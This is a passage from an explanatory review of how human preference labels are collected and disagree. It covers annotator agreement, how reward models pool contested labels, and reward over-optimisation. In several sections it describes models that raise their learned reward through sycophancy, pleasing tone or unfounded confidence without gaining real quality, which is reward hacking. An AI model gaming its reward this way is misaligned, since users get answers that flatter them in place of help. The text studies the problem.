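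The best systems already scored close to the annotators. RankZephyr and the GPT-based rankers scored between 0.78 and 0.80 when they started with good enough results, and the margins of error were too wide to distinguish them from the annotators. Parry and colleagues knew of no system above 0.81 in 2025, and suggested that any higher score might come from fitting the original labels too closely.

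A new system that scored 0.85 would predict the NIST assessor's judgments better than two specialists who had read the same passages. On the dysarthria query, that might mean it had learned to favour the interpretation the assessor happened to choose, which would not help a searcher who meant the other one.

However, 0.81 isn't a fixed upper limit. Taking the lower of the two annotators' grades for each passage gave 0.76, taking the higher gave 0.79, and averaging them did best. Averaging ten people's grades might do better still, because their quirks and mistakes would cancel out. A system that predicted what most people want could then beat 0.81 without having adapted to the original assessor. Researchers could test this by having new people judge the leading systems' results and seeing whether the improvement persists, though Parry and colleagues warn that judging a collection again is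 extremely expensive.

The systems had more room to improve at finding everything relevant. The annotators' average list had a recall of 0.86 in its first 100 passages, compared with 0.67 for the best language-model rankers, even when the researchers ignored passages nobody had judged. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they chose from passages already collected for them, while a ranker that only reorders another system's results can't recover what that system missed.

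## Why do preference annotators disagree?

Some annotators are careless, but people also have different values and tastes, read words such as "helpful" differently, and sometimes have no settled preference to report. Two people comparing the same answers typically agree 60 to 80 percent of the time. When they disagree, their choices alone rarely show why.

### How often do annotators agree?

Ouyang and colleagues reported that OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time.

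Several later studies also measured agreement. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had four workers compare each of 500 pairs of answers, and *TaP* (2025) describes a similar check on 300 pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, analysed every annotator's labels for HelpSteer2 and for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart.

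| Labels | Whose judgments | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Contractors, compared with one another | Ranking of several answers | About 73% agreement |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | Crowdworkers, compared with researchers | One of two answers | About 63% agreement |
| Bansal and colleagues | One worker, compared with the majority of three others | Either answer, or equal | 62.7% agreement, with half credit for some ties |
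| *TaP* | Annotators, compared with one another | Either answer, or a tie | Nearly 80% agreement |
| MultiPref | Four annotators per pair | Either answer, or a tie, with strengths | 39% of pairs split, weighted kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five annotators per pair | A separate score for each answer | 24% of pairs split, weighted kappa 0.39 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person, three days later | Five-point scale from one answer to the other | 68.0% chose the same side again |

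The datasets shouldn't be ranked by these percentages, because the rules for counting agreement differ. Bansal and colleagues gave half a point when one side said "equal" and the other picked an answer. Under that rule, two people who chose at random, using each option about as often as the workers did, would score about 55 percent, so the workers' 62.7 percent is only modestly better than guessing.

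A pair is also more likely to be split when more people label it. Suppose each of four annotators independently picks the more popular answer 88 percent of the time. Any two of them will agree on 79 percent of pairs, but at least one of the four will dissent on 40 percent. MultiPref's annotators split on 39 percent of pairs, so any two of them could agree about as often as two annotators in *TaP*.

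Agreement also depends on which answers people compare, since almost everyone can recognize a very bad one. NVIDIA left the items with the most disagreement out of the public version of HelpSteer2, so agreement measured on that version will be higher than it was across all the items. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's scores for 300 answers had an average correlation of 0.967. A correlation that high is much easier to reach when the answers range from excellent to terrible than when they are all fairly good.

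Raters can agree often by chance, and chance-corrected measures such as kappa solve only part of this problem. In *Play Favorites* (2025), three trained raters all gave the same score 81 percent of the time. If 93 percent of answers deserve the same score, three raters who each give that score to a random 93 percent of answers will all agree about 80 percent of the time. Their kappa would be near zero, but kappa can also be low for careful raters when nearly all the labels are the same, so *Play Favorites* reports raw agreement as well.

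*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides the most useful figure for explaining disagreement because it compares people's choices with their own earlier ones. Participants rejudged answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT themselves, yet they chose the same side again in only 51 of 75 cases. They were more consistent when they had originally called an answer "much better" (73.9 percent) than "slightly better" (58.6 percent), though with so few cases that gap could be due to chance. If people often depart from their own earlier choices, two people with identical values will also disagree fairly often.

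### Four causes of disagreement

Carelessness is easiest to see when an answer has obviously failed. In PRISM, one model replied to a question about the end of the world by repeating the question word for word. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the same participant scored this reply 1 once and 47 another time, presumably without reading it properly the second time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour, though some of these may not have been careless.

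Annotators can also disagree because they value different things, even when they read the same answer carefully. When a model in PRISM answered "Does God exist?" with just "yes", three participants gave it 71, 17 and 17. Their scores would probably differ just as much if they spent longer deciding.

Annotators' backgrounds predict such differences poorly. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful the same 150 requests to an AI would be. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3 percent of the variation in ratings, or 6.9 percent when the model included interactions between traits. Features of the requests explained 27.3 percent. Li and colleagues point out that the requests were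 bound to account for most of the variation because they ranged from harmless to dangerous. Even so, a developer couldn't predict much about an annotator's ratings from a questionnaire about these traits.

Some annotators want the same things for the user but understand the instructions differently. When comparing the three replies to the woman who asked about ibuprofen, an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative might pick the essay, one who takes it to mean supportive might pick the reassurance, and one who takes it to mean actionable might pick the short warning. All three may want her to avoid kidney damage and may be following the instructions as they understand them.

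Finally, an annotator may have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on two findings from the behavioural sciences. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Such answers, called non-attitudes, come from people who have no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others showed that people often form constructed preferences, which they work out on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. One PRISM participant gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply may have seemed balanced to the participant one time and evasive the other.

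A constructed preference can still carry information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks answer A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a model could reasonably learn. A label that reflects a non-attitude gives a model nothing to learn, but it looks like any other label in the dataset.

### What do annotators disagree about?

Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator on each side thought the answer they preferred was significantly better.

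To find the causes of disagreement, the researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories of cause. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the categories' shares add up to about 160 percent.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes the server and the other imitates its command line | 20% | 22% |
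| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings for comparing two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat for a beginner | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
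| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum or say it can't be solved | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to decline the premise of a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. This may help explain why verbosity and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated in HelpSteer2. If some annotators like long answers and others like short ones, their preferences cancel out in the average, but the annotators still disagree on individual pairs.

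Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. The taxonomy makes that plausible, but the method can't establish it. The researchers inferred the causes from the text of the answers, which can't reveal whether an annotator clicked the wrong button. A disagreement caused by a misclick could still be classified under "length" if one answer was long and the other short. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the answers, which some annotators may have missed, not mistakes in the labelling.

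The shares also don't show how often the same features occur in pairs on which all annotators agreed. If 40 percent of those pairs also contained answers of very different lengths, length would be a poor explanation for disagreement. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

Disagreements over safety and over two kinds of refusal were fairly common in MultiPref but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample. The prompts could explain this difference even if the annotators had similar values, because HelpSteer2 may have contained few prompts that led to refusals or potentially unsafe answers.

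### Ratings and rankings can pick different winners

If people have settled preferences, it shouldn't matter much whether they score two answers separately or choose between them. Bansal and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model released in 2023. Some workers rated each answer from 1 to 7, and others saw both answers and chose one or called them equal. The researchers converted each pair of ratings into a choice by treating the higher-rated answer as the preferred one.

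The two methods gave different results for about 59 percent of pairs. However, most of these conflicts involved a tie:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and rankings gave the same verdict | 40.6% |
| One method gave a tie and the other picked a winner | 45.0% |
| The methods picked opposite winners | 14.2% |

Ties between ratings are common because a seven-point scale is coarse. Workers gave many answers the maximum 7, and someone who has given both answers a 7 can't show that one is slightly better. When both methods picked a winner, they agreed about two thirds of the time, which is well short of perfect but less alarming than the 59 percent figure suggests.

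The human results also mix the effect of the question with differences between people. Thirteen workers did the rating and a separate group of 13 did the ranking, so the conflicts would include ordinary disagreement even if the two methods measured the same thing. When workers in a further test rated both answers side by side, their ratings conflicted with the original ones in 58 percent of cases, almost as often as the rankings had. Bansal and colleagues think people look for different qualities when they see answers together. But these workers were still rating, not ranking, so much of the conflict may come from ties and noise.

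GPT-3.5 provides better evidence that the format matters. It performed both tasks on about 42,000 pairs, and its two verdicts conflicted on 58 percent of them, which differences between people can't explain. Most conflicts again involved ties, and the model picked opposite winners in only 8.9 percent of pairs.

Some workers' comments suggest how the format could change a judgment. In one case, workers who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Workers who rated the answers separately marked the denser one down for being dense and not following the instructions. Psychologists have known about such reversals since at least 1971, when Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that people may choose one option over another yet put a higher number on the one they rejected.

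The format can also affect which model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged by ranking, the ranking-trained model's picks beat a reference model's answers 45.1 percent of the time, compared with 39.2 percent for the rating-trained model's picks. The ranking-trained model's advantage disappeared when people judged by rating instead.

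### One person, several scores

Ghafouri and colleagues go further than other researchers and argue that many labels don't reflect a genuine preference. They searched PRISM for cases where the same person had scored nearly the same prompt and answer more than once. Of 683 such pairs, 136 (19.9 percent) had scores at least 15 points apart. One participant gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

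The paper also reports some much higher figures. The median participant was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of similar pairs, and an appendix shows that scores differed by at least 15 points in 54.9 percent of 43,933 pairs. That larger set probably consists mostly of different answers to the same prompt, since PRISM contains about 42,000 such comparisons. People have good reason to score different answers differently. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that PRISM participants gave the answers they chose an average score of 81.7 and the others 54.1.

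Only 65 of the 136 pairs behind the 19.9 percent had identical answers. In 44 of those, the answers also came from the same model, and Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 by cause. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts (such as a high score for a reply that only repeated the question) and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57 percent of the 44 cases, but not necessarily 57 percent of all preference labels. The researchers classified only cases that were already inconsistent, and they acknowledge that this can't show how common each type is. They also inferred the type largely from the content. Since they assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, they nearly always counted an inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude.

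Some of these scores may result from PRISM's interface rather than from participants changing their minds. After the opening message, participants saw two answers from the same model side by side, scored both and chose one. They had to choose even if the model produced the same text twice. Several of the published examples, such as a reply to a thank-you, clearly come from the middle of a conversation. Four of the nine examples include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale. A participant who raised one slider to 100 and left the other near the middle may just have been picking between identical answers.

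Kirk and colleagues, who created PRISM, did a similar check without selecting for inconsistency. They found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical answers, nearly always replies to the same opening prompt. The scores differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. When different people scored an identical answer, their scores spanned 35.4 points on average.

People could usually see the identical answers together, so the small differences within one person's scores don't prove that preferences are stable over time. The wide range between people doesn't show that they have different values either. Many of the shared answers were greetings, and three people scored the same greeting 24, 100 and 1, so they may have used the slider differently.

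### Does rewording a request change the verdict?

For their second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues used the harm ratings from PluriHarms. They found seven pairs of similar requests and compared each person's ratings of the two requests in each pair. In 35.7 percent of 673 comparisons, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

However, the researchers thought that one request should be rated as more harmful in four of the seven pairs. One pair concerned what a school records about its pupils, and only one of the two requests was for personal details. A person who rated that request 20 points higher would have understood both correctly. After allowing for such differences, the researchers classified 11.6 percent of the comparisons as strongly inconsistent.

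The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers considered both versions equivalent. In these pairs, 16.7 percent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. But the annotators as a group rated one version 15 points more harmful than the other. The milder-sounding version mentioned maximising the reactor's power output, which some of them may have taken for an engineering goal. If so, the two versions weren't quite equivalent, which matters a good deal when there are only three pairs.

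PluriHarms also differs from preference data because its annotators rated how harmful a request was, on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than choosing between two answers. An annotator who can't decide whether a request deserves a 40 or a 70 might still find it easy to say which of two replies handles it better. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests, so PluriHarms should produce more disagreement than a typical sample of prompts.

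### Did inconsistent annotators change the harm verdicts?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of PluriHarms prompts. To measure consistency, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm. For each person, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings, so a lower ratio meant greater consistency. Most people's ratings varied less within themes than in random sets, and the more consistent half rated harm 13.2 points higher on average.

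Careful judgment can look like inconsistency under this measure. Suppose five requests about privacy range from innocent to dangerous. Someone who rates all five at 90 looks consistent, while someone who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 looks inconsistent despite having told them apart. The person who rates everything at 90 also has a higher average, so the link between consistency and strictness may come partly from how the researchers measured consistency.

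The 18.6 percent figure also doesn't match the paper's details. In the simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and counted it as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. When they drew only from the more consistent half, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3 percent. When they drew only from the less consistent half, it changed for 11. The published figure seems to come from adding the two counts, although only the 17 changed because the less consistent annotators had been removed.

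Even 17 may not be a large number. Many of the prompts were close calls, so some verdicts would probably change if the researchers removed half the annotators at random. Comparing the two would show how much of the effect comes from inconsistency.

### Could carelessness or ordinary noise explain it?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain their annotators' inconsistencies. They say the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and judge clear-cut items consistently, and vary with the wording and type of content, which random lapses wouldn't explain.

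The point about attention checks has some force, although passing one shows only that someone was paying attention at that moment. The point about content is weaker. Eighteen of the 44 PRISM cases were greetings, thanks and similar small talk, where people have little reason to concentrate, so carelessness could easily be more common there.

Another objection is that better statistics could account for the noise, for instance by extending the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how reliable each annotator is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such methods exist, but argue that different causes of disagreement need different treatment. They would exclude or give less weight to non-attitudes, improve the question when people construct their preferences on the spot, and fix the task when people misunderstand it. They would keep genuine differences in values in the data. They also argue that inconsistency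 shifted harm ratings in one direction, whereas ordinary noise would shift them in both.

The case for separate treatments is convincing even if the paper overstates how common each problem is. A model that gives every unreliable label less weight treats a bored annotator the same as one who is torn between two reasonable answers. The argument about direction is weaker because it relies on the doubtful measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

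### Why consistency checks miss a different construct

Consistency checks can reveal carelessness and unsettled preferences because both tend to make a person's answers change. They can't reveal that someone is steadily measuring the wrong thing. Suppose an annotator's score for an answer is *c* + *e*, where *c* is the score the answer deserves under that person's understanding of "helpful", and *e* is a random slip. If the person scores the answer again, the difference between the two scores is:

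(c + e₁) − (c + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

The annotator's understanding of "helpful" cancels out. The check therefore measures only the slips, whether *c* represents usefulness, kindness or length.

The annotator who takes "helpful" to mean supportive would choose the reassuring reply about ibuprofen today and again next week, even if the replies were swapped or the woman's question were reworded. Another annotator might understand that the reply should help her decide safely, but waver between the short warning and the essay. A developer who kept only the most consistent annotators would keep the first and might drop the second, leaving labels that are more reliable but less valid.

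Besides interviews, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing for differential item functioning, which means checking whether groups that otherwise judge alike disagree on particular kinds of item. For example, two groups might agree on factual questions but disagree whenever one reply is more comforting. That pattern would suggest they understand "helpful" differently, although they could also share a definition and disagree about how much comfort matters.

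Comparing groups won't help if everyone makes the same mistake, like the two annotators who both rewarded confidence in answers to tax questions.

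## What does a reward model learn from mixed and contested labels?

A reward model learns a single score for each answer, which blends the tastes of all the annotators with all the qualities they responded to, such as usefulness, warmth and length. Random labelling mistakes mostly cancel out as the dataset grows, but mistakes that many annotators share remain in the score. Training a language model on that score can then move it towards the answers where those mistakes are largest.

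### What pooling hides

Suppose many annotators compare the short warning about ibuprofen (answer A) with the warm reassurance (answer B). Sixty percent of them care most about safety and choose A with probability 0.95. The other 40 percent care most about comfort and choose A with probability 0.05. Overall, A wins 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59 of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts this into a reward gap of ln(0.59 / 0.41), or 0.364.

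The gap would be the same if everyone leaned slightly towards A and chose it 59 percent of the time. In the divided group, however, the pooled gap matches neither side's preferences. Labels from the safety-minded annotators alone would give a gap of 2.94, and labels from the others alone would give −2.94.

Asking everyone twice would distinguish the divided group from the group with a mild preference. People in the divided group would repeat their first choice 90.5 percent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), compared with 51.6 percent in the other group. A standard reward model can't use this information, because it receives the prompt, the answers and the label but not the annotator's identity.

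Developers often discard information about disagreement before training by keeping only the majority's choice. If three of five annotators prefer one response, the dataset records the same result as if all five had.

Zhang and colleagues tested how reward models handle such pairs. They trained models on the majority's choices in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, then used them to score 500 new pairs from each dataset. The table shows the average probability that a model gave to the answer it scored higher.

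| New pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Annotators preferred different answers | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The models predicted weaker preferences for ties, but their predicted preferences were about as strong on contested pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's weakened the predicted preferences overall without solving this problem. Using a small reward gap to identify contested pairs worked slightly worse than guessing.

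One likely reason is that the answers in contested pairs often differ in large, obvious ways. A model that has learned the majority's preference for detail will score a long answer far above a short one, even if many people would rather read the short one.

AI judges that compare answers directly have a similar weakness. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8 percent of contested MultiPref pairs and 73.1 percent of agreed ones. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request, the judge chose the compliant answer 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. In six pairs with ambiguous requests, one model asked for clarification, and its answer lost five times. Six cases are weak evidence, but a chatbot that asked the woman with the sore back which tablets she takes might lose too.

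### Pooled rewards follow a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns from the pooled labels of people who differ. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't given to the model, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. They proved that under certain conditions, the model ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of being preferred to each of the others.

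Training adjusts each answer's reward until the formula predicts as many wins for that answer as it actually had. If every pair of answers appears equally often, the answer with the most wins therefore gets the highest reward, regardless of which answers it beat.

Ranking replies by Borda count can produce an order that most annotators would reject. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank the three replies about ibuprofen in the order warning, reassurance, essay. The other 40 percent dislike bad news and rank them reassurance, essay, warning. The warning beats each of the other two 60 percent of the time, so its Borda count, the average of its win rates, is 0.6. The reassurance beats the warning 40 percent of the time and the essay every time, for a count of 0.7. The essay's count is 0.2, so the reassurance ranks first even though 60 percent of annotators prefer the warning.

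The reassurance gets the highest reward, about 0.31 above the warning, although most annotators prefer the warning to it. The fitted rewards reproduce each reply's total number of wins but get all three individual comparisons wrong:

| Comparison | Actual wins | Wins predicted by the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Warning over reassurance | 60% | 42% |
| Warning over essay | 60% | 78% |
| Reassurance over essay | 100% | 82% |

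If the developer had never included the essay, the warning would have come first. Including a reply that nobody ranks first can therefore change which of the other two a chatbot learns to give. The majority could also put the warning first by pretending to prefer the essay to the reassurance. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have a reason to misreport their preferences in this way.

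The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons, and a model that can give any answer any reward. Real datasets often contain only one pair per prompt, so a reward model has to generalise from other prompts. The example shows how a reversal can happen, but not how often it does.

Borda counts also ignore how much each answer matters to the people who judge it. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a chatbot to advise college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose the information benefits each of the 20 percent who need it by 10 points and annoys everyone else by 1 point. Including it benefits students by an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but answers that include it lose 80 percent of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

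More comparisons wouldn't fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Recording how strong people's preferences are would help the low-income students, but it would also give more influence to anyone with extreme views.

The instructions given to labelers can also be hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness labels, on its separate labels about harm, and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

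| Labels used for training | Jailbreaks where the harmful reply scored higher | Helpfulness choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model trades off helpfulness against harm, which no annotator had to consider. It predicts helpfulness nearly as well as the first model, but it still scores the harmful reply higher in a quarter of the jailbreaks. These results come from scoring existing replies, so they don't show how often a chatbot trained on the combined reward would give a harmful one.

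### When the cheaper quality wins

A single annotator can also mix constructs, by choosing answers partly because they are useful and partly because they are pleasant to read. Suppose a reward model has learned this mixture:

reward = 0.6 × usefulness + 0.4 × pleasingness

These labels favour usefulness. If one answer is a unit more useful and the other a unit more pleasing, the more useful one has a reward 0.2 higher and is preferred 55 percent of the time.

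Suppose that training can change the language model by a total of at most 4. Making its answers one unit more useful takes a change of 2, because the model has to get more facts right. Making them one unit more pleasing takes a change of 1, because a kinder tone is enough.

| Use of the budget | Usefulness gained | Pleasingness gained | Reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on usefulness | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
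| Half on each | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| All on pleasingness | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |

The reward is highest when no effort goes into usefulness, even though usefulness has the larger weight, because each unit of effort adds 0.3 to the reward when it goes into usefulness and 0.4 when it goes into pleasingness. Putting effort into usefulness would add more only if the labels gave usefulness more than two thirds of the weight.

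This extreme result depends on every unit adding the same reward. In practice, a fourth expression of sympathy probably adds less than the first. If the reward rose with the square root of each quality, the best plan would devote slightly more than half the budget to usefulness, and the answers would improve in both respects. Real training probably falls between these two cases. Wen and colleagues' experiment was close to the extreme case, because training raised evaluators' approval while correctness barely changed.

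### Does the stability of search rankings carry over?

The averaging that keeps search rankings stable also works when developers compare two finished chatbots on thousands of prompts. One annotator's preference for brevity will often offset another's preference for detail, but if annotators share a preference for confident answers, the more confident chatbot will still have an advantage.

Training a language model differs from evaluating a search engine on a test collection because the answers change during training. The search engine has already returned its documents when the assessor reads them, so an assessor's mistake can help or hurt it only by chance. The language model keeps producing new answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely, including those that score well by mistake. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from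 Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimisation changes which answers the model gives, and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate.

The divided annotators show how this affects people in a minority. A common form of training, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, has a simple ideal result:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / λ)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and λ sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller λ allows more optimisation. If the model starts out equally likely to give the warning or the reassurance, then with a reward gap of 0.364 and λ = 0.1 it ends up giving the warning 97 percent of the time. The reward gap came from a 59 percent majority, but the chatbot behaves almost as if people had been unanimous. The majority is right in this case, but an equally large majority for the reassurance would lead the model to give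 the reassurance 97 percent of the time.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a reward is a good guide at first and a bad one later. A model gives each of two ordinary answers 49 percent of the time and a third answer 2 percent of the time. The answers have true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward is 60 percent quality and 40 percent an irrelevant feature. Only the third answer has that feature, with a score of 1, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the worst answer gets the highest reward.

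| Training | Share of the third answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild training improves quality because it mostly replaces the second answer with the better first one. Stronger training makes the bad third answer dominate. A developer who checked the reward model on the starting model's answers would have had little warning, because the reward model ranks the two common answers correctly and the third hardly ever appears.

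Average rewards can be equally misleading. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that people can prefer answers that agree with the user in nearly every comparison, while the fitted reward for those answers is lower on average. Suppose every disagreeing answer has a reward of 0. Nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 2, and the tenth is so bad that its reward is −20. Agreeing answers win 79 percent of comparisons with disagreeing ones, but their average reward is −0.2. Training would make the agreeing answers with a reward of 2 more common because they have the highest reward, even though the average suggests that the reward model discourages agreement.

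Search research may have a slower version of the same problem, since Parry and colleagues suspected that some ranking systems had adapted to the original assessors' opinions. The stability of search rankings therefore depends more on how little systems have been optimised against the judgments than on anything specific to search. Reinforcement learning does as much of this optimisation in one run as a research community would do in years.

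### Errors that do average out

Not every bad label does lasting damage. Suppose annotators would choose one answer over another 80 percent of the time, but a faulty button reverses a random fifth of all labels. The first answer now wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the time. The reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but the first answer still has the higher reward, so with enough labels the reward model would learn the right order.

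Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that the fitted rewards rank the answers by their average value if the hidden influences on each answer's value are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Ordinary random noise meets this condition.

Experiments in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) support the theory. The researchers used a large reward model instead of human annotators to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Arena, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and the large model scored its picks.

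Each small model's best gain grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of labelled comparisons. The trend held when the researchers randomly reversed 33.6 percent of the labels, although the formula then accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in the results, instead of 99 percent. The researchers suggest that when labels are noisy, more data is needed before the errors average out.

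That growth is very slow. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40 percent. The theory also implies that developers should let the model move away from its starting point no faster than log M grows, because the labels can't support faster optimisation. Aouad and colleagues used the large model's scores to find the point where each small model did best, which a developer with only human labels would find harder to do.

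The noise in this experiment was also unusually harmless, because it reversed labels most often when two answers were nearly equal in quality and was not biased toward any style. Human disagreements often concern length, format or safety, and people tend to miss errors in confident answers. Those mistakes depend on the content of the answer, so a reward model can learn them as if they were part of quality.

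### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), researchers at OpenAI, measured what happens when training optimises too strongly for a learned reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they treated the reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard of quality and trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 comparisons that it had labelled. They then optimised answers against a small model and scored them with the gold model.

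The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, much like the quality column in the three-answer example. When optimisation consisted of generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest reward, this formula fitted the gold score:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d* measures how far the answers have moved from the starting model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α reflects the early improvement, and β reflects the damage from moving too far. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β and vanishes at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula with log *d* in the brackets fitted better. More labels and larger reward models both gave better gold scores.

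Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in quality to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the labelled pairs, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error alone can't explain the fall. If a reward equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, half of any increase in the reward is real improvement. Quality then rises more slowly than the reward but never declines.

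The gold model always chose the answer it scored higher, so its labels were perfectly consistent. Over-optimisation can therefore happen without annotators disagreeing or making random mistakes, because a reward model can learn imperfectly even from consistent labels. Gao and colleagues also note that their experiment leaves out the gap between what people label and what they actually want. Developers who use human labels face this gap as well as imperfect learning.

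Methods without a separate reward model have the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a formula of the same kind fits direct preference optimization and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh labels slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before. New annotators can mark down a strange answer that the old reward model scored highly. They are less likely to correct a bias towards confident errors if they have the same bias.

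### Equally accurate reward models can teach different habits

A more recent experiment found that quality levelled off instead of falling. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from the Qwen and Llama families against small reward models from the same two families. They used the average score from two larger reward models as the gold standard for quality. Between 41 and 66 percent of the increase in the small reward models' scores had no matching increase in the gold-standard score.

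The gold score stopped improving but dropped very little. Wang and colleagues attribute the small drop to the penalty on moving away from the starting model, and quality fell slightly more in a run with a weaker penalty. This fits the earlier results, because Gao and colleagues used no such penalty in most of their experiments.

The two reward models learned from the same pool of labels and predicted the gold standard's choices equally well, with 79.8 percent accuracy on new pairs, though the Qwen model needed far fewer pairs to reach that accuracy. To compare their effects, the researchers asked the models trained with them ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, laws and companies that don't exist.

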